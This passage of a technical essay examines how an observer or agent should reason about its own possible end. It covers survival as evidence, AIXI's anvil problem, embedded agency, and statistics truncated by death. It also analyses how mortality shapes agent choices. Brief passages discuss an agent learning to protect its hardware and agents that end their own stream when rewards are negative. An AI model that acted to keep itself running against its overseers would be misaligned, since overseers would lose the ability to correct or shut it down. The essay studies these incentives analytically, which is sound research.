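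Survival is therefore evidence only about the risks an observer has run. A robot that has crossed the same road 10,000 times has good reason to think the crossing is fairly safe, but it has learned little about a different road. This makes the tenth theorem less alarming as a prediction of behaviour, because a cautious agent keeps most of its initial beliefs about the dangers it avoids.

### Is survival evidence at all?

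Some people object that an observer should learn nothing from its own survival, because anyone who checks whether they are alive will find that they are, whatever the hazard was.

A thought experiment about a firing squad makes this hard to accept. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. Suppose that a marksman who aims to kill misses one time in ten, and that before the shots the prisoner gave odds of a million to one against a plot to spare him. The probability that all ten miss is one in ten billion if they aim to kill, but they are certain to miss if there is a plot, so the odds are now about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a plot. It would be strange for him to ignore this evidence on the grounds that he would otherwise be dead, especially since a spectator who saw the same misses would reach the same conclusion.

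A related argument is that the historical record cannot include disasters that would have wiped out everyone able to record them. In discussions of human extinction, this gap is called the *anthropic shadow*. Some people infer that the Cold War must have been more dangerous than our survival suggests, because no one would be here to discuss it if it had gone badly.

This argument is right that the observed frequency of endings should not be used as the hazard, because no observer has ever recorded its own end, and so the frequency is zero for safe and risky observers alike. But the length of the record is still evidence about the hazard, because risky observers seldom have long records. Updating on that length with Bayes' rule does not treat the hazard as zero. It already allows for the possibility that we were lucky in a dangerous world, so a further correction for the anthropic shadow would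 count that possibility twice.

The general reply is that an observer can rule out a case in which it would have died just as it rules out any other case that conflicts with what it observed. Suppose a walker takes the left-hand path through a wood and later learns that one of the two paths was mined. He concludes that it was the right-hand one, because his own experience rules out the left. He would reason in the same way if he learned that a fallen tree had blocked one of the paths, or that someone had painted one of them pink.

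Now suppose the mine clicks a minute before it explodes. A walker on the mined path would hear the click while still alive and know which path he was on. A walker on the other path hears no click and infers from the silence, in the ordinary way, that he is safe. He learns nothing more when the minute passes without an explosion. If survival were no evidence, his beliefs would have to depend on whether the mine would have clicked before exploding, even though he took the safe path and his experience was the same either way.

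Updating on survival also makes beliefs more accurate. The 1,122 observers that survived 20 steps have an average squared error of 0.097 if they update on their survival, and 0.25 if they ignore it and keep a belief of 0.5. Bets are a less reliable test because observers that die can't collect their winnings or pay their debts.

This reply assumes that the observer existed, and had some belief about the danger, before surviving it. The reply is harder to apply to questions such as how likely life was to begin, because no observer existed at the start. For hazards within a life, the assumption holds from the first observation onwards, so I think the objection to updating fails.

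### The deaths of others

An observer can learn things from other people's deaths that it can't learn from its own survival, such as that its hazard will rise in old age. The life table applies the share of people at each age who died within a year to an imaginary group of 100,000 births. Of the 97,162 men in the group who reach 30, 202 die before 31. At 90, the yearly hazard is 0.159, which is 76 times the hazard at 30.

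A 30-year-old who uses the table as a forecast adds the hypothesis that his own hazards match the group's. His forecast also depends on which group he chooses. At 30, a woman's hazard is less than half a man's, and splitting people by health or occupation would produce further differences. He must also assume that the rates will hold, since the table's figures for 80-year-olds come from people born in the 1940s.

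The alternative hypothesis is that the observer is exempt from whatever kills other people. His own survival slightly favours this, as follows from the tenth theorem. Suppose the odds at birth are 1,000 to 1 that a man faces the hazards in the table rather than being exempt. On the Social Security Administration's figures, these odds fall to 972 to 1 if he survives to 30, to 508 to 1 if he survives to 80 and to about 10 to 1 if he survives to 100. Surviving to 30 barely changes the odds because a man who faced the common hazards would very probably have lived that long too.

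The hypothesis that an observer faces the same hazards as others is difficult to state in a model that describes only that observer's stream of observations. In such a model, another person's death is just a pattern in the stream. A program can predict that other bodies will stop moving and still output observations for this observer forever. For the deaths of others to count as evidence about its own end, the observer needs hypotheses in which it is one of many similar beings and its observations depend on what happens to its body.

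*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) provides part of what such a hypothesis needs. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, using hypotheses about whole "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment. A joint description of two similar agents is shorter than one of two dissimilar agents, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours universes with similar agents in them. What an agent knows about itself then becomes evidence about others, and what it knows about others becomes evidence about itself. The paper's results are about how agents behave, such as whether a copy will cooperate, but the same preference for short descriptions should also favour a common explanation of how similar bodies break down.

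An observer that watches another body die doesn't see a data stream end. One suggestion for teaching a machine about the danger of being destroyed is to build several identical machines, destroy one, and let the others read its output. They would receive garbage and could infer that their own inputs would turn to garbage if they were destroyed. That might be enough to make them careful, but it would teach them to expect bad data to keep arriving, not to expect the data to end.

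### The anvil problem

An observer can also study its own hardware. This raises the anvil problem from Yudkowsky's dialogue, which is whether a predictor that models only its inputs can infer that destroying its hardware would end those inputs. In the usual example, AIXI controls a robot, and critics fear that it would drop an anvil on the robot's head to see what happens, because its hypotheses cover what the camera will show next but not whether the camera will still exist.

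The critics argue that adding programs that halt to the agent's list doesn't help, because the shortest program that fits the data so far will contain no instruction to halt. Such an instruction adds bits, and the agent can never experience halting, so it never gets data that would justify them. A person understands that an anvil crushing a brain and a brain processing an image are both physical events, but a model that starts from the sensory data treats them as different in kind.

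Part of this criticism is mistaken, because the usual universal prior already includes programs that stop. The point about extra bits is better, but those bits only lower the weight of the programs that stop. Two programs might be identical except that when the anvil lands, one stops and the other prints blanks forever. They have made the same predictions so far, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed since the beginning. The program that stops gets about one part in 1,025 of their combined weight if it is 10 bits longer, and nearly all of it if it is 10 bits shorter. The agent's forecast of whether it will stop therefore depends on the programming language used to measure length.

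Specialists in AIXI have replied that for the agent there is no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "nothing" forever with a fixed reward. This is true of its choices if that reward is zero, because the two models of death are then equivalent. They add that every learner, including a human child, is ignorant of some dangers until it experiences them or is taught about them. Engineers could train AIXI as parents train children, by giving it low rewards whenever it approached something dangerous. It would then avoid anvils without believing that its stream could end.

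Critics answer that people also have pain to protect them, and that those who can't feel it often seriously injure themselves. Defenders accept that something like pain might be needed and point out that designers can build it into the rewards. This makes a good case that AIXI could behave sensibly around anvils, but it is an incomplete answer to the predictor's question, because an agent can learn to avoid the anvil and still expect an endless stream of observations if the anvil falls.

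The agent can learn a good deal about its hardware. It could see its own camera in a mirror or find its design documents in a filing cabinet. But it can't represent exactly that the computer in the mirror is calculating its choices, because AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses.

Harmless tampering might teach the agent something close to this. Suppose engineers alter the computer so that the robot raises its left arm when the agent has chosen the right. If the agent works out what it would have chosen and compares that with what the robot did, it can learn that physical changes to the computer corrupt its actions. It may then infer that crushing the computer would corrupt them permanently. This gives it a reason to protect the computer, although it has only learned that it could lose control of its actions, not that its data could end.

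### Putting the observer inside the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens when a model treats the agent as part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI with a person playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running his mind. The most direct remedy is to apply the universal prior to a single sequence containing both actions and percepts, which produces an agent they call joint AIXI.

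Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment in which every percept copies the action before it. The cause is a weakness in the universal prior that appears when an adversary chooses every second bit of a sequence. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause this failure.

Normalising the joint prior fixes the failure in any deterministic environment, but it also sets the probability of stopping to zero, which makes it an awkward fix for an observer interested in its own end. Wyeth and Hutter also prove the result only for percepts that continue forever.

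Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring propose a more radical model, in which the agent is only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its world. This makes the agent's destruction easy to represent, because overwriting those bits destroys it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

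Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that belong to the universes they predict. But their requirements for a theory of such agents leave out cases in which the agent or the environment changes the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), such as when an anvil falls on the agent.

Defenders of *updateless decision theory* argue that it already avoids the anvil problem. An agent using this theory has preferences about the world instead of about its inputs. It considers possible universes, finds what in them depends on its decision procedure's output, and picks the output with the best results. If it drops the anvil on itself, fewer things will depend on its later decisions, so it will usually prefer not to, and it can decide this without predicting what it would observe afterwards.

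Critics reply that the theory doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to universes, or how an agent would recognise its own decision procedure in a physical object. These are large gaps. The proposal also doesn't help an observer that only predicts, because such an observer has no preferences about the world but still needs a probability for its next observation.

Such an observer could get evidence from a temporary shutdown. Suppose the observer is a robot that someone switches off at two o'clock and on again at three. If its inputs didn't depend on its hardware, it should have received an hour of blanks. Instead, one frame shows a clock at two and the next shows it at three.

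A program that simulates the room and prints a frame whenever the camera sends one fits this record. It prints nothing while the power is off. If an anvil destroys the camera, the same program never prints again, and it needs no extra instruction to halt. A program that prints blanks whenever the camera is silent has already made a wrong prediction, and one that treats permanent silence differently from temporary silence needs extra bits. The robot still has to generalise from an interruption that ended to one that won't, but it can support that inference with its own data. The robot would lose this evidence if the designer filled every gap with blanks.

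## When can an observer ignore its own end without changing its other predictions?

If an observer's hazards are the same under every hypothesis it is considering, it can treat its stream as endless and still correctly forecast what the next observation will be if it arrives. This holds even if the hazards are large. If they differ between hypotheses, ignoring them can distort the forecast. Questions about longer stretches of the stream can depend on when it ends, even if the hazards are the same under every hypothesis.

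### Why equal hazards cancel

Suppose each hypothesis consists of a series of hazards and a *data model*, which gives every string x a probability p(x), assuming the stream lasts long enough to deliver it. The observer has received a string x of n observations and wants the probability that the next observation, if there is one, is a 1.

To receive that observation, it must survive n + 1 steps. Let S be the probability of surviving them under a given hypothesis, and let w be the hypothesis's prior weight. The forecast is then

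(sum of w × S × p(x1)) / (sum of w × S × p(x))

where both sums run over all the hypotheses. If S is the same for every hypothesis, it is a common factor of the top and the bottom, so it cancels. The result is

(sum of w × p(x1)) / (sum of w × p(x))

which is the forecast of an endless-stream model with the same data models and the same prior weights.

The coin observer with hypotheses 0.5 and 0.9 illustrates this. After 1, 1, 1, a hazard of 0.01 under both hypotheses multiplies 0.3593 and 0.427 by the same 0.99^4, so their ratio is still 0.841. A hazard of 0.5 under both would multiply each number by 1/16 without changing the ratio. A higher hazard makes the fourth toss less likely to happen, but it doesn't change the probabilities the observer should assign to the outcomes if the toss happens.

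The hazard can depend on the data. If a robot's hazard is 0.3 after a reading of 1 and 0.1 after a reading of 0, whichever hypothesis is true, then S depends only on the readings so far, and it still cancels. The observer also doesn't need to know the hazard. It can spread its belief over many possible hazards, as long as it considers them independent of the data model, because the average survival probability is then the same for every data model.

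The universal prior doesn't guarantee this independence. It weights a data model and its hazards by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and a program with one shared mechanism may be shorter than one with two separate mechanisms. For example, a program that simulates a failing battery could account for both the robot's dim camera images and its high hazard.

### How large the error is when they differ

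We can also calculate the error from ignoring hazards that differ. Give each hypothesis the weight it would have after x in the endless-stream model, and let q be its probability that the next symbol is a 1. Averaging with these weights, the correct forecast minus the endless-stream forecast is

(average of S × q − average of S × average of q) / average of S

The top line is the covariance of S and q. It is zero if the hypotheses all assign the same probability to survival or all assign the same probability to the next symbol. An informative ending (one whose hazard differs between the hypotheses) therefore changes the forecast only if the hypotheses that make survival more likely also tend to give the next symbol a higher or lower probability than the others do.

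Statisticians draw a similar distinction for experiments. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer called stopping "noninformative" when the reason for ending an experiment reveals nothing about the unknown quantity beyond what the data reveal. For example, a researcher might toss a coin until it lands heads three times in a row. This stopping rule depends on the tosses, but it is noninformative because anyone who has seen them learns nothing more about the coin from the stopping. If a machine tosses the coin and the experiment ends when it jams, the stopping is informative if the machine jams more often with a heavily weighted coin. James Berger and Robert Wolpert argued in *The Likelihood Principle* (1984) that when stopping is noninformative, the reason for it shouldn't affect the conclusions.

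A researcher outlives the experiment and can use its ending as evidence, but a mortal observer can only use the fact that its stream has not ended. The observer's likelihoods therefore include the chance of surviving each step but never the chance of stopping. Either chance can be ignored under the same condition.

### A food that may be toxic

An observer eats the same unfamiliar food at every meal and receives one observation per meal. The food is either safe, with a hazard of 0, or toxic, with a hazard of 0.1 per meal. At first the observer considers the two equally likely. Neither kind causes symptoms during the first ten meals. At meal 11 the observer gets a rash with probability 0.1 if the food is safe and 0.8 if it is toxic.

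An endless-stream model leaves out the hazard. The first ten observations are the same for both kinds of food, so the weights stay at 0.5 each, and the predicted probability of a rash is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

If the food is toxic, the chance of receiving observation 11 is 0.9^11, or about 0.314. Given that the observation arrives, the probability that the food is toxic is 0.314/(1 + 0.314), or about 0.239. The correct forecast of a rash is then 0.761 × 0.1 + 0.239 × 0.8, or about 0.27.

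We can check this by counting people. If 1,000 people eat the safe food and 1,000 eat the toxic food, about 314 of the second group survive to report on meal 11, and 251 of them have a rash. So do 100 of the first group. In total, 351 of the 1,314 people reporting have a rash, or about 27%.

The error grows with the number of meals before the first possible rash:

| Meal at which a rash first becomes possible | Chance of surviving to report on it if the food is toxic | Forecast that counts survival | Forecast that ignores it |
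|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 21 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 51 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The error also affects what the observer concludes from the rash. If an observer using the endless-stream model gets a rash at meal 11, it assigns a probability of 0.89 to its food being toxic, when the correct figure is 0.72. It overestimates this probability even though it is certain that it will receive another observation.

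The error is large in this example because the observer's survival is the only evidence from ten uneventful meals. If a rash were possible at every meal with the same probabilities, the observer could soon tell which hypothesis was true. Eight rashes in ten meals would favour the toxic hypothesis by about 830,000 to 1. Counting survival would reduce this to about 290,000 to 1, which makes no practical difference. The hazard matters most when the danger has no symptoms and the observer has little other evidence about it.

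An endless-stream model can still give the correct forecast of 0.27 if its builder starts from the mixture with hazards and normalises the whole mixture, as Solomonoff proposed. If the builder normalises each hypothesis separately, the forecast is 0.45 again. The two procedures always give the same forecast if the hazards are the same under every hypothesis.

### Will every observation be a success?

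A forecast about the whole stream may depend on the end time even when the next forecast doesn't. Laplace's rule of succession shows this for a finite batch of items.

A batch contains N items, each of which will either pass or fail a test. The inspector considers every number of passes from 0 to N equally likely and tests the items in random order. The chance that the first n items all pass is then 1/(n + 1), whatever the batch size. This is because the results have the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to have any value. With such a coin, the number of passes among the first n items is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 values from 0 to n.

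After n passes, the next item therefore passes with Laplace's usual probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever N is, as long as there is another item. The probability that all N items pass is

(1/(N + 1)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

which tends to zero as N grows. After 100 passes, the forecasts are as follows:

| Items in the batch | Next item passes | All items pass |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
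| 201 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 1,100 | 0.990 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| no limit | 0.990 | 0 |

The third row is an example from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes it in a history of the problem. If 100 cases have gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan admitted that this conflicts with how people think, and explained that they also rely on a belief that nature follows uniform laws.

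The last row applies to an observer with an endless-stream model. After 100 successes, it is still certain that it will eventually see a failure. If it instead faced a 0.01 hazard of ending at every step, independent of the data, it would expect 99 more observations and have about a 0.60 chance of never seeing a failure. Both observers give the next observation, if it arrives, a 0.990 probability of being a success.

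Much of this gap comes from Laplace's prior, which gives no weight to the universal law that every item must pass. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932. In its simplest version, as Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, the law gets a prior probability of one half, and Laplace's prior applies only if the law is false. After n successes, the probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 successes, the chance of never seeing a failure is about 0.990 for an endless stream and about 0.996 for one with the hazard of 0.01. An observer that gives universal laws substantial prior probability therefore has less reason to worry about its stream's length, at least while the data fit a law.

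An observer can also predict a fixed number of steps instead of its whole future. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) contrast the claim that nature will produce only 1s forever with the claim that it will do so for the next 1,000 periods. They study reasoners whose probabilities add up correctly over finitely many cases but perhaps not over infinitely many. Such a reasoner may keep doubting the first claim however many 1s it sees. But if it initially gave endless 1s some positive probability, it must eventually become confident of the second claim. The same argument, applied to one step instead of 1,000, shows that the universal prior gives high probability to another 1 after a long run of 1s.

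A mortal observer can use this result to predict what the next 1,000 observations will be if they arrive, provided its hazard doesn't depend on the hypothesis or the data. But it may take a long time to become confident. Laplace's rule gives endless 1s a probability of 0, though an observer using it still becomes confident about any fixed number of steps. The observer needs to see only 1s for 98,999 steps to be 99% sure that the next 1,000 will also be 1s.

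### Symmetric beliefs that can't go on forever

Laplace's inspector can always add another item to the batch without changing any forecast about the earlier ones, but some other beliefs about a finite series can't be extended in this way.

An observer's beliefs about a series of draws are *exchangeable* if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, so that 110 is as probable as 011. For example, if an observer draws both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball, red then black and black then red each have probability one half.

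The observer cannot treat these draws as the first two of three with the same symmetry. The first two draws never match, so by symmetry no other pair can match either. But three draws with only two colours must contain a matching pair.

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that beliefs about an endless series of 0s and 1s are exchangeable exactly when they are a mixture of coins, meaning that the observer could have reached them by imagining a coin of unknown bias. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, use the two-ball urn to show that the theorem fails for finite series. The urn's two draws always differ. If a coin's chance of a 1 is p, two tosses are both 1s with probability p² and both 0s with probability (1 − p)². For both probabilities to be zero, p would have to be 0 and 1 at once, so no mixture of coins can match the urn.

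The difference affects predictions. A card player who has seen ten red cards from an ordinary shuffled deck knows that 16 of the remaining 42 are red, so the chance that the next one is red has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Under any mixture of coins, a run of red cards can never lower the chance of another.

Statisticians nevertheless routinely use mixtures of coins for finite data. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) points out that real experiments involve only finite series, and that researchers treat de Finetti's theorem as an approximation and use known bounds to assess its error. The standard bound comes from *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980). If an observer has exchangeable beliefs about n draws with two possible results, a single mixture of coins gives every event that concerns only the first k draws a probability within 2k/n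 of the observer's own.

For 10 draws out of 1,000, the error is at most 0.02. For 10 out of a million, it is at most 0.00002. For half of the draws or more, the bound is 1 or higher, which is uninformative. Diaconis and Freedman also show by example that the rate k/n can't be improved. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) similarly describes the error in their urn result as roughly proportional to the share of the urn that the observer samples.

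The bound limits the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio. If an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of drawing ten reds in a row without replacement is about 0.0006. The chance of tossing ten heads in a row with a fair coin is about 0.0010. These differ by only about 0.0004, but an insurer that paid out on such runs of reds would overestimate its costs by about 65% if it used the coin's probability.

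The bound on the error grows with k, the number of draws the observer asks about, and shrinks with n, the number its beliefs cover, whether or not it lives to make them. A short life therefore reduces the error, because it leaves fewer draws to ask about. The approximation becomes poor when the supply of things to observe is nearly exhausted. Wagenmakers and colleagues call infinite sequences "useful fictions" as long as the infinity doesn't qualitatively affect the analysis. That condition seems to hold for a few draws from a large urn, but not for the last cards in a deck.

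### Estimates for people who never die

A hazard that is the same under every hypothesis can still affect forecasts more than one step ahead if it depends on the data. For example, the earlier robot has a hazard of 0.3 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. If each reading is equally likely to be a 1 or a 0, the probability that the next reading is a 1, given that it arrives, is 0.5. Given that the reading after it also arrives, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.7/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.44, because the robot is less likely to survive to the second reading if the first is a 1.

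Studies of ageing have the same problem. Researchers test a group of people every year, and those whose scores fall are often the ones who die. Some statistical methods treat scores after death as ordinary missing data and in effect extend each person's trend past death. The resulting averages describe an *immortal cohort*, a group in which nobody dies. *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) credits the term to a 2004 paper by Dufouil, Brayne and Clayton.

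Kurland and her colleagues illustrate the effect with four imaginary people who take a memory and thinking test, scored from 0 to 100, every year from age 70.

| Participant | Score at 70 | Score at 72 | Score at 75 | Continued trend at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 84 | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| C | 84 | 76 | dead | 64 |
| D | 65 | 35 | dead | −10 |

At 75, the two survivors have an average score of 82. The immortal cohort's average is 54.5, and it includes a score of −10, which is impossible on this test. The average of the living is also misleading, because it rises from about 81 at age 70 to 82 at age 75 even though no one's score has improved. The rise occurs because the two people with the steepest declines have died.

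The researchers then compared the methods on real data from the Cardiovascular Health Study, which followed 5,888 older Americans. They analysed the 3,814 participants who were at least 70 at the start and took the same test every year for up to ten years. During that time 1,356 of them, or 36%, died. The researchers filled in scores that were missing for other reasons, such as a missed appointment. For people who joined at 70, the two approaches gave these average scores:

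| Estimate | Age 75 | Age 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Immortal cohort | 86 | 77 |
| People alive at that age | 91 | 87 |

The average falls nine points in four years for the immortal cohort and four points for the living. A health service planning dementia care for 79-year-olds needs the estimate for the living, since only they will use the care. But Kurland and colleagues warn that the four-point fall isn't the decline a typical person can expect, because the average at 79 covers only a selected part of the group averaged at 75.

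In this field, missing data are *ignorable* if the recorded scores contain the information that explains why a record broke off, and if the rules that govern the scores are separate from those that govern the breaking off. This is close to the condition under which hazards cancel. A researcher can then correctly estimate how a person's score changes from year to year without modelling why people leave the study. Continuing the trend for someone who has moved away estimates a score that exists but that nobody recorded, whereas someone who has died has no score to estimate.

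Extending a trend past its end can still answer a sensible question. Doctors may want to know how a patient's tumour markers would have developed without a liver transplant, and Kurland and her colleagues accept that extending the trend past the transplant may be valid for that purpose.

The choice also affects comparisons between groups. Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman (2017), in *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, examined lung function in Swedish twins aged 80 or over. Death accounted for 24% of the measurements being missing, and dropout for another 27%. Smoking appeared to speed up the decline in lung function more under a method that fills in missing values by continuing people's trends than under a simple analysis of the people still taking part. More of the smokers died, so the first method had more values to fill in for them. Some of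 the difference comes from dropout, which the simple analysis doesn't correct for.

According to Wen and colleagues, Dufouil and her co-authors considered immortal-cohort estimates generally inappropriate unless survival is independent of the outcome. Odd Aalen and Nina Gunnes disagreed, arguing that these estimates allow a fairer comparison when a treatment keeps people with poor outcomes alive for longer. Among the four imaginary people, for example, a drug that kept C alive with a score of 64 would have lowered the survivors' average at 75 from 82 to 76, and so would have looked harmful. This is a good objection to comparing treatments by survivors' averages alone, but the immortal cohort's scores are still not a forecast of anyone's future.

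A 70-year-old who wants to know whether she will still be thinking clearly at 79 needs a forecast that accounts for the chance that she dies first. Kurland and colleagues calculate such a forecast by counting people as healthy if they are alive and score at least 80. Among participants who joined at 70, 82% of women and 75% of men were healthy at 75, and 70% of women and 54% of men were healthy at 79.

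## Does the assumption mispredict how mortal agents behave?

A mortal agent may refuse a risk that an immortal one would take, so a theorist who leaves out the ending can predict the wrong choice. But some mortal agents choose exactly as a slightly less patient immortal would. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the agent can influence its chance of stopping at each step and whether it knows which step will be its last.

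### A safe action and a risky one

Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that picks one of two actions at every step. The safe action earns a reward of 1. The risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the stream has a one-half chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The agent weights the first step's reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on.

If the agent always plays safe, its expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. If it always takes the risk, it gets the reward at step t only if it survives t gambles, which has a chance of 1/2^t. Its expected total is then 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3. Gambling once and then playing safe gives 0.75, so the agent does best to play safe from the start. A theorist who ignores the endings calculates a total of 2 for always taking the risk, and so predicts that the agent will take it.

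The prediction is wrong only if the hazard is large enough:

| Hazard of the risky action | Always take the risk | Always play safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

The two policies are equally good at a hazard of 1/3. At lower hazards, the theorist who ignores endings overestimates the value of the risky policy but still predicts the right choice.

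The value of the risky action also depends on how the theorist interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent expects 1 at every step after its model stops making predictions. They note that this raises the value of the risky policy. That value is now 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy, so the agent takes the risk even though the environment's probabilities have not changed.

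### Moving every reward below zero

In the 2/3 calculation, an agent that has stopped earns nothing more, which amounts to a reward of 0 at every later step. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about the effect of this zero on an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end its stream at once. If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. (They set aside cases in which every available action is worth 0, since the agent then has nothing to decide.)

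An action that ends the stream immediately has a value of 0. If rewards can't be negative, some other action has a positive value, so the agent prefers it. If all rewards are negative, every way of continuing has a negative value, so the agent prefers to end the stream immediately.

This is surprising because the level of the rewards normally makes no difference. In an endless stream, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers the total of every policy by the same amount, so the agent's preferences don't change. When streams can stop, the subtraction costs a long life more than a short one. In the two-action example, it gives the following totals:

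| Rewards for safe and risky action | Safe | Risky, counting endings | Risky, ignoring endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1 |

The endless model predicts the risky action in both rows. The mortal agent chooses the safe action in the first row and the risky one in the second, partly because stopping spares it further losses. A theorist who ignores endings therefore predicts the second choice correctly but misses one of the reasons for it.

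A theorist can remove this dependence by giving the agent an explicit death state whose reward moves with the others. If that reward also falls by 3, the risky policy is worth −2.33 in the second row, and the agent chooses the safe policy again. But the theorist then has to specify what being dead is worth relative to everything else. The theorist can't infer this from the agent's other choices if none of them affected how long it lives, because adding any constant to its rewards would have left those choices the same.

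Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect as a safeguard by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They accept that such an agent would pose a safety risk of its own.

### A hazard as extra impatience

An observer that only predicts can ignore a hazard that is the same under every hypothesis, but an agent choosing between rewards at different times has to account for it, even if the agent's actions don't affect the hazard.

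Suppose an agent values a reward one step away at 0.99 of the same reward now, and also has a 0.01 chance of dying at every step. The later reward is then worth 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the same reward now. If the agent is offered 100 now or 102 at the next step, it values the later reward at 99.97 and takes the 100. A theorist who left out the chance of death would value the later reward at 100.98 and predict that the agent would wait.

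The theorist can fix this by changing the discount factor instead of modelling death. An immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.9801 per step ranks every plan in the same order as the mortal agent, so it predicts the mortal agent's choices. This works if the chance of death per step is constant, the agent can't change it, and death counts as a reward of 0.

People's risk of dying rises with age. If a man would discount the future by a factor of 0.97 a year ignoring the risk of death, including the Social Security Administration's death rates lowers that factor to about 0.968 at age 30 and 0.816 at age 90. A model that assumes he lives forever can still represent him if its discount factor changes with age in the same way, but the theorist then needs a life table to choose the factors.

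Nobody could tell whether an agent is mortal or merely impatient from choices it makes under a single constant hazard, but the two behave differently when the hazard changes. If the agent with the combined discount of 0.9801 moves somewhere with a hazard of 0.001, its discount rises to about 0.989, and it will now wait for the 102. An immortal agent that discounts by 0.9801 will still take the 100. A theorist who has put mortality into the discount may therefore fit past behaviour well and still mispredict the effect of a safer job or a new medical treatment.

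### A known last round

A constant discount can't represent an agent that knows exactly when it will stop. Such an agent gives the next step its usual weight until the last step, when the weight drops to zero. The best-known illustration is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

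Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. If the chance of another round is always c, two players who keep cooperating each expect a total of 3/(1 − c). A player who defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, for an expected total of 5 + c/(1 − c). Cooperating is at least as good if c is 0.5 or more.

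| Chance of another round | Cooperate throughout | Defect from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |

With c at 0.90, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and in theory the players can cooperate throughout. If they instead know that it will last exactly ten rounds, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both players defect there. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 9 either. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round.

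A theorist who models the ten-round game as endless therefore mispredicts every round if the players reason this way. The seriousness of the mistake in practice depends on whether real players do.

### The horizon the players perceive

The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that a model of a game should describe the situation as the players see it. An endless model is better if they expect after each round that there will be another, even though play is certain to stop, while a finite model is better if they have a definite last round in mind. On this view, neither the players' mortality nor the actual number of rounds determines which model to use.

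A correction in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows how the choice of horizon affects the interpretation of an experiment. Language models played a prisoner's dilemma that always stopped after 15 rounds. The first version of the paper scored their cooperation against backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. But the prompts gave the current round number without saying when the game would end, so the models had no known last round to reason back from. The revised version treats the game as one with an unknown horizon, in which cooperation can be a sensible strategy. The models' average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15, which would have counted as a gross error if they had known the game would end there.

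Rubinstein's argument is persuasive, but a theorist could easily abuse it by picking whichever horizon fits the observed behaviour and then claiming that the players must have perceived it. To avoid this, the theorist needs separate evidence of what the players believe, such as the instructions they received or an experiment that varies those instructions.

### Experiments with people

Laboratories cannot run endless games, so the standard substitute is random termination, according to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). The players know the chance that the game will continue after each round. The games that experimenters call infinitely repeated are therefore finite-stream models with a constant hazard, and they are certain to stop.

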